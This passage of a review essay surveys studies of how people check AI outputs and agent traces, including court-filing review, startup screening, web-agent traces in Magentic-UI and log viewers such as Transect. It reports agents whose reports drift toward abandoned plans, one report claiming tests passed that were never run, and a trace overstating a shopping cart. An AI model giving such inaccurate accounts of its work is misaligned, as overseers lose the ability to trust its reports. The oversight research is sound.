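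Deciding first is practical when the evidence is a photo of a meal. With a summary of sixty documents, an overseer would have to read the documents before deciding, so the summary would save no time. A compromise is to show some of the evidence first without asking for a decision. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for food scientists that does this. The tool answers questions using a *knowledge graph*, a database of things and the relationships between them, such as which foods contain which chemicals and which diseases those chemicals are linked to. Software extracted the relationships from over 155,000 papers.

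Lee and colleagues began by watching five students use an ordinary chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. The researchers had planted errors, for instance by swapping positive and negative links to disease. The students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for something that matched. One skipped checking when the answer was as expected.

VArify therefore starts with a short summary of the evidence and a diagram of the relationships. The answer appears only after the user ticks a box to confirm they have reviewed both. Six food-science researchers tried it, with mixed reactions. One looked for answers in the diagram before ticking the box. Another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box.

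Some of them did find real problems. One doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source, and read that scientists had injected curcumin into the blueberries as an experimental treatment. The extraction software had wrongly recorded the treatment as an ingredient. PaperTrail's extraction could make the same kind of mistake, and a reader who saw only the extracted claim would have no way to notice.

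The researcher caught this one because it sounded wrong to a food scientist. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if the software fails to retrieve something the user doesn't know about, nothing on the screen will reveal the gap. They didn't plant errors in this second study or include a comparison group, and they don't claim that VArify reduces overreliance. A model also writes the opening summary, so users could become attached to that summary instead of the answer.

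### Sixty articles arranged around a summary

In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layout of the documents helps people verify a summary, much as Jigsaw's linked views seemed to help students with a terrorism puzzle. Their system splits a summary into claims, uses a model to label each one as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and highlights the relevant sentences in the sources.

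Eighteen people used it on three sets of 60 news articles, with a different layout for each set. One layout was a plain list. Another placed the articles by how they related to the summary, with the most relevant nearest it. The third grouped articles on similar topics. All three layouts had the same labels and evidence links.

| Average | List | Arranged by summary | Grouped by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
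| Correct answers, of 10 | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Minutes taken | 12.25 | 8.24 | 10.68 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.64 | 6.31 | 6.24 |

These are large gains, but more than half of the improvement in accuracy came from naming the topics in the articles and estimating how many articles covered a topic, which people could do without reading the summary. Knowing the topics can still expose a big omission. In the researchers' demonstration, a summary of 60 articles covered business news but left out a group of 26 science articles, which stood apart on the screen. A single missing caveat wouldn't stand out in this way. The test sets each combined two very different subjects, such as crime and sports, so the groups were probably easier to see than they would be in most collections.

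The layouts helped much less on the three of ten tasks about whether the sources supported the summary. Neither layout significantly helped people find the unsupported claim. Grouping by topic raised the share who found a contradicted claim by 17 percentage points, but that is a net gain of three people out of 18. When people had to pick out the documents behind a label, the summary layout made them more confident but not significantly more accurate.

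None of the tasks required people to find a claim that the model had labeled wrongly. An overseer using such a system would need to do that, because a wrong "supported" label gives them a reason not to check the claim.

### Experts who believed the diagram

Lee and colleagues designed VArify partly in response to a finding that even experts can over-trust wrong answers that come with helpful-looking graphs. The finding comes from *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, in which Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) watched 14 data and AI specialists use a system called LinkQ. Eight of the specialists rated themselves as highly experienced with knowledge graphs. In LinkQ, a language model turns the user's question into a database query, and the system displays a diagram of the query and another showing which step the model has reached.

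The researchers warned participants that LinkQ made mistakes, put caution icons on the screen, and included questions it tended to get wrong. Some people explained the mistakes away. When LinkQ answered that *Gladiator* won the Oscar for best picture in 2023, one participant doubted the answer because the film was old, but suggested the recent sequel might have won. When LinkQ wrongly found no security vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, another reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none. Experts studied the query diagram and tended to believe the answer if the query looked like one they would have written, and one expert was certain of the answer before running the query.

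But seven of the 14 participants opened linked sources to confirm answers and five cross-checked related facts, while four accepted answers without further checks. Li and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers people accepted, and they had no comparison group without the diagrams. Three participants had also helped with the early design of LinkQ. The study is good evidence that experts can be misled, but the claim that the diagrams misled them is based on participants' comments and the researchers' observations.

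Li and colleagues suspect that the problem came mainly from the diagram of the model's progress, which participants liked best. Fok and Weld's argument would explain why the diagram didn't protect them, since knowing that the model is searching for a film doesn't let them check whether it found the right one. One participant wanted to see which other entries called "Poseidon" the model could have chosen. VArify lists such alternatives, which helped one of the food scientists, who wondered why so few foods had links to heart disease. The software had searched for the narrower term "pulmonary heart disease", and the right term was in the list.

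## Reviewers of court filings and business proposals

Links to sources should help most when a reviewer has a fixed list of facts to find in a long file. Court staff in Los Angeles do this kind of work when they review requests for *default judgments*, which a court can grant when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant for this task in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*.

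The lawsuits came from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue the people who owe them. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so usually nobody points out mistakes in the plaintiff's paperwork. The court handles as many as 30,000 of these requests for judgment a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as an expired deadline for suing, should have prevented the judgment. In 10% the amount should have been lower, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct first.

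### How the assistant cites the file

A case file averages about 55 pages, some of them scanned. For each part of a legal requirement, the assistant works in four steps:

1. It retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotes and tables it needs to judge the requirement.
3. Ordinary software searches for each quote or table in the original file and discards any it can't find.
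4. The model uses what is left to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the evidence.

The reviewer sees the recommendation, the explanation and the quotes, and can open the original page with the cited passage highlighted. The third step should stop the model from inventing a quote. The model can still choose the wrong quote or miss the page that matters. In both cases, a reviewer who follows the link will still find a genuine sentence.

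### Sixty-six law students

The reviewers were 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. Each then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Everyone had the case files and a checklist of seven requirements, but only some had the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster, saving about 90 seconds per case. The table gives the published percentages, and the counts can be calculated from them.

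| Requirement | Accuracy without → with assistant | Defects caught | Valid items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and deadline for suing | 78% → 88% | 29 → 31 of 32 | 42 → 23 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% → 95% | 11 → 12 of 14 | 26 → 9 |
| Debtor's address | 85% → 92% | 13 → 12 of 19 | 25 → 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% → 93% | 3 → 3 of 6 | 22 → 11 |
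| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% → 91% | 11 → 17 of 18 | 13 → 18 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% → 98% | no defects | 10 → 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 97% → 99% | no defects | 7 → 3 |
| All seven | 88% → 94% | 67 → 75 of 89 | 145 → 77 |

Only the gains on the first three requirements were statistically significant. Checking these requirements means searching many pages for a specific fact, so this is where the assistant could save reviewers the most work.

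The assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting paperwork that was in order. They made 76 fewer mistakes with it, and 68 of those were false rejections. They caught only eight more defects, which could be chance, and six of the eight involved a single requirement. The court's staff, however, tend to accept requests they should reject. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none over these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Staff who hardly ever reject a request have few false rejections to avoid, so the assistant would mainly benefit them by helping them catch more defects, and the evidence that it does so is much weaker. But they have less time than the students did and may miss more defects that the assistant could point out.

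The results are also less certain than they look from the very small p-values. They come from 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without, but 66 people doing 12 cases each would have produced nearly 800 in total. Worledge and colleagues don't explain the gap. At 12 cases each, 17 people would produce 204 reviews, so a few unusually careful students in one group could have noticeably changed the results.

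### When the assistant was wrong

The assistant alone would have made 106 mistakes in 1,428 recommendations, an accuracy of 92.6%. Worledge and colleagues found that students corrected most of these mistakes. They also found some overreliance, because students without the assistant judged more of the same items correctly, though the difference was only a few cases per requirement.

Yet students with the assistant made 91 mistakes, only 15 fewer than the assistant alone, so they must have overturned nearly as many right recommendations as wrong ones. If they corrected 60 of the assistant's mistakes, for example, they also introduced 45 of their own. Students with the assistant did slightly better than either alone, but their advantage over the assistant was about one percentage point and not statistically significant.

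A difference that small may be within the error of the answer key. Research assistants, also law students, labeled each case three times, and the majority label became the key. On the last payment date and deadline, two labelers agreed only 88% of the time, which is also how often students with the assistant matched the key.

### Summaries of testimony

The court assistant shows reviewers parts of the file but doesn't summarize it. Worledge's team describes an earlier experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues compared AI-written summaries of legal complaints with AI highlighting in the complaints themselves. Among 206 law students, highlighting cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work. Perhaps the students still had to read the complaint to check the summary.

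*Depositions*, the transcripts of sworn testimony before a trial, often run to hundreds of pages, so lawyers want summaries of them. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that helps check these summaries. A language model lists the key facts in the transcript, each with page and line numbers, and another model compares the list with the summary. A lawyer choosing between two summaries can see which facts appear in both, in only one, or in neither. A lawyer correcting one summary gets a list of missing facts and doubtful citations, and can click through to the testimony.

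In one example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The testimony it cites supports the amount but doesn't mention life insurance. The software labels the citation "insufficient" but also "accurate" and "covered", and a hurried lawyer could easily take two good labels out of three as a pass.

Farzi and colleagues describe the design and demonstrate it on nine transcripts. They did not test it with users, so it is unknown whether lawyers catch more errors with it. Like PaperTrail's red cards, the list of facts can reveal an omitted fact only if the model extracted that fact.

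### Forty-eight health proposals

Reviewers of business proposals have less to look up than reviewers of court filings. MIT Solve, a program that funds social entrepreneurs, received 531 applications for a 2024 competition on access to health care. In a typical year, screeners reject about half the applications before the judges see them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 of the applications and collected 3,002 decisions. Seventy-two of the screeners were MIT Solve staff, judges and other affiliates, and the rest were students or recent graduates.

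Screeners checked each application against five criteria, all of which it had to meet. The three objective criteria were whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge and depended on technology. The other two, which were more subjective, were whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve a judge's time.

Each person worked under two of three conditions:

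- no AI recommendation
- GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the application on each criterion
- the same recommendations with written reasons, about 200 words each

Reviewers could always see the full application and open an AI-written summary in a separate tab, so even those without recommendations could get some AI help. A countdown limited reviewers to 2.5 minutes per application, less time than most people would need to read all five sets of reasons.

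GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 applications, 11 on objective grounds and 17 on subjective ones. Agreement with it rose from 54% without its advice to 73% with bare recommendations and 75% with reasons. The small difference between the last two figures hides a larger one:

| Decisions that agreed with GPT-4 | No advice | Recommendation | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recommended passing | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
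| It recommended rejecting on objective grounds | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| It recommended rejecting on subjective grounds | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

GPT-4's reasons made a clear difference only when it recommended rejecting an application on subjective grounds. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), by the same team, reported that people followed the reasons more when these were persuasive and consistent across the criteria.

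### Were the decisions any better?

Whether a health startup deserves a judge's time is a matter of judgment, unlike whether a court filing contains a sworn declaration. Lane's team therefore had MIT Solve judges rate the 48 applications separately for fit with the challenge, innovativeness, feasibility and impact. If people screen well, the applications they pass should have higher ratings than the ones they reject. The gap, averaged over the four ratings, was 0.19 points when screeners had no advice, 0.36 when they saw only recommendations and 0.33 when they also saw reasons.

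By this measure, people with either kind of AI advice did better than people working alone, probably because people working alone were lenient. They passed 68% of applications, including about three quarters of those GPT-4 would have rejected on subjective grounds. GPT-4 was much stricter, and if the applications it rejected were weaker on average, following its advice more often would improve the selection even though some of its rejections were wrong. The researchers had also given GPT-4 examples of MIT Solve's past decisions, which may have brought its standards closer to the judges'. However, the 3,002 decisions concern only 48 applications, so there are just 48 sets of ratings to compare them with.

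The team has since become more critical of written reasons. In its abstract for a November 2026 talk, published by TECHNIS, a webinar series on innovation, the team reports that bare recommendations improved decisions but written reasons did not. Reasons led people to reject substantially more applications that independent experts rated well. In both versions, reasons added nothing to bare recommendations. Whether advice with reasons is still better than no advice seems to depend on how the researchers score the decisions.

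Co-author Charles Ayoubi gives figures in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a good application, people overruled it about 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, but about 40% of the time if they also saw its reasons. The figures are rounded and cover only some of the 28 applications GPT-4 rejected, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. They suggest bare recommendations could help because people heeded them on weak applications but still overruled most rejections of good ones.

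The team's explanation is that people read the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. That is plausible given the 2.5-minute time limit, but the evidence is indirect. People took about the same time to decide in all three conditions. Among people shown reasons, those who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule GPT-4's objective rejections, but they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

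### Citations or something else?

The two experiments suggest that citations may help reviewers, while written reasons may only persuade them. Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment, which tested links and explanations separately, also suggests this. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that written explanations somewhat increased reliance on AI predictions without substantially changing accuracy.

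The court experiment adds little support, however, because the assistant gave short written reasons as well as citations, and no published comparison shows how students did with its recommendations alone. The assistant was also right more often than the students. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would have scored 4.3 points higher than students working alone, which is about four fifths of the 5.3-point gain. The HBS AI Institute describes an earlier field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether recruiters put in less effort when their AI was better.

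Whether reviewers can check the advice probably matters more than whether it comes with reasons. The best evidence is from the innovation experiment, where GPT-4 gave reasons in the same format for rejections on subjective and objective grounds. The reasons increased agreement with the subjective rejections by 11.5 points but didn't increase agreement with the objective ones. A screener can check the application for a prototype, but can't look up whether a project deserves a judge's time. This comparison is imperfect too, since the 11 objective and 17 subjective rejections were of different applications, and people already agreed with GPT-4 more often about the objective ones.

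Expertise doesn't explain much here. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) describes all 228 screeners as experienced, but more than two thirds were students or recent graduates, and giving reasons for GPT-4's rejections affected their responses about as much as it affected the experts'. Experts may do better where they know what a mistake looks like. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) describes research on skin cancer diagnosis in which clinicians were more likely than non-experts to catch the AI's errors.

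The effect of the stakes is harder to assess. A wrong default judgment can cost someone part of their wages, and a wrong rejection can deprive a startup of its chance of funding, but the participants received gift cards, small payments or course credit however well they judged. Higher stakes might make reviewers more careful, though not necessarily more interested in reasons. In the loan-approval experiments in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people whose bonuses depended on repayment sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that it penalized non-White or female borrowers.

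Researchers could test what citations contribute by giving some court reviewers the recommendations without citations, and by giving MIT Solve's screeners reasons that quote the application. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which will give staff time to get used to the assistant and perhaps to stop opening its citations.

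## Users checking what a web-browsing agent did

Unlike the Los Angeles reviewers, someone checking a web-browsing agent has no existing case file to compare its work against. The agent decides which sites to open, and most of what the user can read afterwards is the agent's own account of what it did there. In three studies at Microsoft Research, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes from this kind of record. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents.

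The agent ran in Magentic-UI, an interface that lets it operate a browser, run code and work with files. A Magentic-UI trace contains the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, regular screenshots and a final answer. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

### The price of an aquarium ticket

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

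Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. This happened in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. If the two-year-old gets in free, the calculation is

- Savings = 4 × (2 × adult price + youth price) − cost of passes

A youth price that is $5 too high therefore adds $20 to the savings. The arithmetic is still right, and the final figure looks just like one based on real prices.

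The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. If residents paid $5 less per ticket, the savings would fall by $60. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Three participants noticed that ticket prices also varied by day. One wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so an answer they scored as correct could still have been wrong for a particular family.

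Reading the trace more carefully would not always have helped. In another task, the agent had to add a pizza to a shopping cart. According to one trace, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

Participants found the traces wordy and repetitive, and some didn't follow up on their doubts. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

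### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a trace:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes, in order.
- The *text with citations* justified the answer and briefly described how the agent had reached it. Clicking an underlined phrase opened a screenshot.
- The *list of requirements and assumptions* began with a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right. Below it were decisions that affected the answer, such as assuming that a family buying museum passes wouldn't bring guests.

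All three designs opened screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and the full trace was always available. Participants judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each design. Eight of them had taken part in the first study.

| | Flowchart | Text with citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
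| Average minutes per answer | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.7 |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. They are weak evidence about which design is best, because each design came with different tasks, and one or two hard questions could account for the flowchart's low score. The scoring also differed between designs. Participants could reply that they had insufficient information, and the researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. The list may have done better partly because people spent a third longer on it.

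The researchers made all the displays by hand, based on the agent's account of events. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the checklist still showed a tick. Displays generated automatically could add further mistakes.

### Why a sensible process reassured people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a logical plan and still get a step wrong. A flowchart for the aquarium task might read "find ticket prices, multiply by four visits, subtract the cost of passes", and it would look the same whether the agent had found the youth price or guessed it.

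Seeing the agent's process helps when its plan is faulty. One participant caught an error in a search for family-friendly hikes by noticing that the agent had no step for checking whether each reviewer had children. But people need to see what happened within a step to tell whether it was badly executed. The specialists who used LinkQ had a similar problem, since they tended to believe an answer if the database query looked like one they would have written.

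An agent's own report can also make its work look more orderly than it was. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what coding agents planned, did and reported, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. When agents followed their plans, their reports matched the log of their actions. The further they departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the log. The comparison is crude because it sorts everything into six types of action, and a typical report makes only four claims.

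The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions, so a report that listed them all would be as long as the log. Unsupported claims are a bigger concern than these omissions. One report included a claim that all tests passed, although the agent had never run any. A reader couldn't tell this from the report, but a reviewer able to run the tests could check whether they passed.

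### Pages the agent never opened

Supporting evidence also led some participants to accept wrong answers, because they could see a screenshot for every criterion they could think of. But the agent had chosen which pages to visit, and as one participant said, "We can only validate by the path they go through."

A task from the third study shows the problem. The agent had to find the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film under two hours long and available on the streaming service Vudu. It answered that no film qualified, but the right answer was *Nosferatu the Vampyre*. Even if screenshots proved that every film the agent checked was too long or unavailable, the answer would still be wrong if the agent had skipped a film that qualified. The same is true whenever an agent reports that something is the cheapest, the latest or the only one of its kind.

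Participants liked the list of assumptions partly because it reminded them of other options. The checklist also showed what the agent had looked for and failed to find. Several participants wanted more of this information, including why a search had failed.

Shortening the display can hide why an agent used a particular source. HANSEL, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built for checking web agents, has a model select the pages behind an answer and tells it to discard abandoned plans and blocked pages. This cuts the average number of pages from 5.2 to 2.4. But if a login page kept the agent out of an official site and it used a worse source instead, the selected pages would show only the worse source. The user would have to go back to the trace to learn why the agent used it.

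### Linking the list to the trace

People disliked reading full traces but still wanted access to them. In the second study, participants ranked the ordinary Magentic-UI trace last overall. But the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put it first on average, because of its detail. Participants went back to the trace eight times when using the list, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the text with citations. One complained that the list broke up the context. A ticked requirement doesn't show when or how the agent established that it was met, so someone who doubts the tick has to find the relevant step in the trace.

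The final display therefore put the list beside the trace and linked them. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an icon took the user to highlighted text and screenshots, and from there they could open the website.

Twelve new participants judged eight answers that Magentic-UI had produced with GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants used the new display for four answers and the ordinary trace for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

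| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds taken when people caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new display. Dividing that by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, or a *g* of 0.65 after the small-sample correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

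The intervals are very wide. The time difference could be anywhere from about 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower, so the new display may not save any time. The accuracy data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a medium-sized loss. Of the study's nine published effects, only the one on confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. Comparisons limited to caught errors or to missed errors are also harder to interpret, because the two displays may have led people to catch different errors.

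The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24 (54%). Overall accuracy rose only because people rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

The new display may also have made confidence less informative. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer reported an average confidence of 5.05 if it was right and 3.64 if it was wrong. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence would no longer have helped someone decide which accepted answers to recheck. For oversight, this is the most worrying result of the three studies, but it needs repeating because the comparison includes only 11 missed errors per display.

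The researchers suspect the green ticks were responsible. This is plausible because the ticks were prominent and repeated the agent's own mistakes. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere, which could leave them feeling they had been thorough. *Looks Fine to Me*, a paper on oversight of AI agents, likewise reports that users in a preliminary 12-person study often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight.

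Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so both a better display and false confidence might matter more outside the laboratory.

### Getting software to find the assumptions

A real product would need a model to write the list of assumptions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well eight models can find decisions that a user should know about. Their tests used software projects instead of web tasks.

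In one test, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's description, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions. The models then had to read the finished code and identify the choices that the description no longer covered. The best score was 0.56, where 1 means finding every deleted requirement with no false alarms.

Another test used 100 real coding sessions. In most of them, the user had later objected to something the agent did, and the models saw only the part before the objection. The best model identified at least one correct piece of evidence in only 61% of sessions. Given the original record, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest third. Organizing the record into linked groups of actions raised the average for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

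An automatic list of assumptions would therefore probably be least complete for long traces, where users most need it. Users could also take a short list to mean that the agent had assumed very little. Two of the Magentic-UI participants raised this concern.

HANSEL selects evidence automatically and found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary for checking an answer. Zhang and colleagues then had 14 people check eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with ordinary source links. HANSEL opened live webpages with the agent's filters and searches restored. Participants could see the agent's full trace in both conditions. They had to submit the right answer, correcting the agent's if necessary.

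Participants succeeded in 46 of 56 attempts with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Successful attempts took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with links, and participants reported less effort with HANSEL. As with Magentic-UI, the evidence is better for a gain in speed than for a gain in accuracy.

### Reading logs that nobody can finish

Some agent logs are far too long for anyone to read in full. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for such logs. They demonstrate it on an agent that wrote a machine-learning paper, launching other agents 79 times to help. Together the agents generated 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

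Transect shows recorded events and AI-written labels on one timeline. Ordinary software extracts the events, such as messages from the human operator and the launch of each helper. A language model then labels each of the main agent's 580 outputs with an activity, such as "debugging" or "writing up". The reviewer can scan the timeline and follow a label back to the output it describes.

In the demonstration, the model labeled only two of the 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the labeling may have left some out because each output got only one label. A reviewer can check the two labeled outputs in minutes, but might have to read hundreds more to confirm that there were no others.

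The labeling model went through the log five times and gave the same answer every time for 82% of outputs. It was fairly consistent, but a model can repeat the same mistake. The developers acknowledge that measuring how often the labels are right would require comparing them with labels from human experts.

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) shows how an automatic label can mislead. The researchers gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong numbers. In one case it returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent used 6 instead without comment. The labelling software looked for a repeated calculation or a phrase such as "double-check" and found neither, so it recorded that the agent hadn't verified the result. A reviewer who saw only that label might think the agent had trusted the calculator. Agreement between verification labels and human reviewers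 was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' viewer shows each label beside its evidence and lets a reviewer correct it.

It also helps if reviewers can tell which parts of a display a model wrote. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) keeps an exact copy of the session at the bottom level. Above it, a model groups the records into steps and phases and draws arrows between them, for example from a piece of evidence to the claim it supports. A reviewer can start from a conclusion and follow the arrows backwards. The arrows are the model's interpretation, so one marked "supports" may be wrong, but the reviewer can open the records beneath it.

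The Transect and LEDGER papers illustrate their tools with worked examples, which don't show whether the tools help reviewers judge better. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested their log viewer on eight people, who answered questions about what agents had done. Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with an existing viewer. They got 93% right with AgentGUI and 80% with the existing viewer, although one person's score of 50% lowered the second figure.

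The questions were about facts in the log, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. An overseer needs these facts but also has to judge whether the work is acceptable, which the study didn't test. Some faults are also much easier to find than others. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a user of another viewer, VibeTrace, who clicked on three error markers and found a search limit, an oversized command and an invalid request. The guessed aquarium price would have had no marker, because it didn't cause a software error.

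To find faults like that, reviewers still have to read some of the log themselves. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, advise reading some of it before relying on automatic labels. They suggest including successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. In their example, a keyword search for refusals missed many that were worded differently, which they discovered only by reading the transcripts.

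## Reviewers who can run tests or question an AI auditor

Reviewers can skip most of a log if software has already tested the agent's work, or if another AI can search the log and answer their questions. Two studies from November 2026 measured how much each kind of help improved people's judgment.

The first concerns agents that keep a library of *skills*, reusable instructions and code for tasks they do often. These agents rewrite their skills as they learn, and a change that helps with a new task can make the agent fail at an old one. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes tests for each skill from records of its past successes and failures, then applies them to every proposed change. Some tests check the final answer, some check that the agent carried out a necessary step, and others check that an old mistake hasn't come back.

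Eighteen graduate students in software engineering each judged 60 changes, half of them harmful, for a total of 1,080 judgments. They saw the edited lines either alone, with three raw traces, or with the tests and their stored results. They did not run the tests themselves. The answer key came from a separate audit of what each changed skill did.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Median seconds | Harmful changes caught | Harmful changes accepted | Harmless changes flagged |
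|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only | 54.8% | 95.2 | 57.3% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| Change and traces | about 67% | 82.7 | 68.0% | 12.1% | 15.9% |
| Change and tests | 84.6% | 61.4 | 85.1% | 7.4% | 6.8% |

(The 67% is calculated from the other published rates.) Students did little better than chance when they saw only the edited lines. Traces helped. Tests helped much more and also saved time.

The two error rates are hard to interpret. Students who saw only the change caught 57.3% of the harmful ones and accepted 18.0%, which leaves about a quarter unaccounted for. Students may have given no verdict on the rest, but Yi and colleagues don't explain the gap. If every uncaught harmful change counts as a miss, students missed 43% with the change alone, 32% with traces and 15% with tests, which is the same order as when only accepted changes count.

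### Why a test result is easier to use than a log

A reviewer reading a log has to know what should have happened and find where the log differs. A test includes the requirement and checks whether it was met.

The difference matters most when something is missing. Yi and colleagues give the example of a skill that retrieves documents, removes duplicates and then ranks the rest. A change improves the ranking method but drops the step that removes duplicates. If a search returns no duplicates, the old and new versions give the same answer. The new log also looks fine unless the reader remembers the missing step. Unlike links from a summary to its sources, a test that requires duplicates to be removed before ranking shows the omission as a failed line, so the reviewer doesn't have to notice it unaided.

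But somebody has to think of a requirement before a test can check it. The tool wrote eight tests per skill by default. In one case it accepted a change that made a skill work for only one customer, because none of the eight tests involved another customer. It did worse on kinds of fault it had not been designed around. When Yi and colleagues introduced changes that made a skill take an irreversible action, such as sending something before checking it, the tests missed 47% of these changes.

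A reviewer who sees eight passed tests could easily forget about the behavior that nobody tested. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), software highlighted the parts of AI-written code that were most likely to need editing, and several programmers similarly took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. Yi and colleagues suggest that auditors also sample cases the tests don't cover, which seems like a sensible minimum.

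### Did the students add anything?

The students' items came from a set of 600 changes, and Yi and colleagues had also scored the tool alone on that set. The tool missed 11% of the harmful changes and rejected 8% of the harmless ones, so it was right about 90.5% of the time. Students who saw its test results were right 84.6% of the time, so they would probably have done better by copying the results.

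Students may therefore have gained the 30 points over seeing the change alone mostly by following the passes and failures, as Jain and colleagues' raters followed AI verdicts, rather than by using the tests as evidence. Checking this would require knowing how students did when the tests were wrong, which the study doesn't report. Even that result would rest on only about 34 judgments, if a third of all judgments came from each condition. The traces are better evidence that showing people what happened can help, because they raised accuracy by about 12 points without offering a verdict to follow.

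The gap between students' confidence and their actual error also fell, from 19 percentage points to 8. This is a better result than in the last Magentic-UI study, where people became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. However, the gap can shrink just because accuracy rises. Someone who is always 75% confident is overconfident by 20 points when they are right 55% of the time. If their accuracy rises to 85%, they are underconfident by only 10 points, even though they have learned nothing about which judgments to doubt.

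### Questioning an auditor

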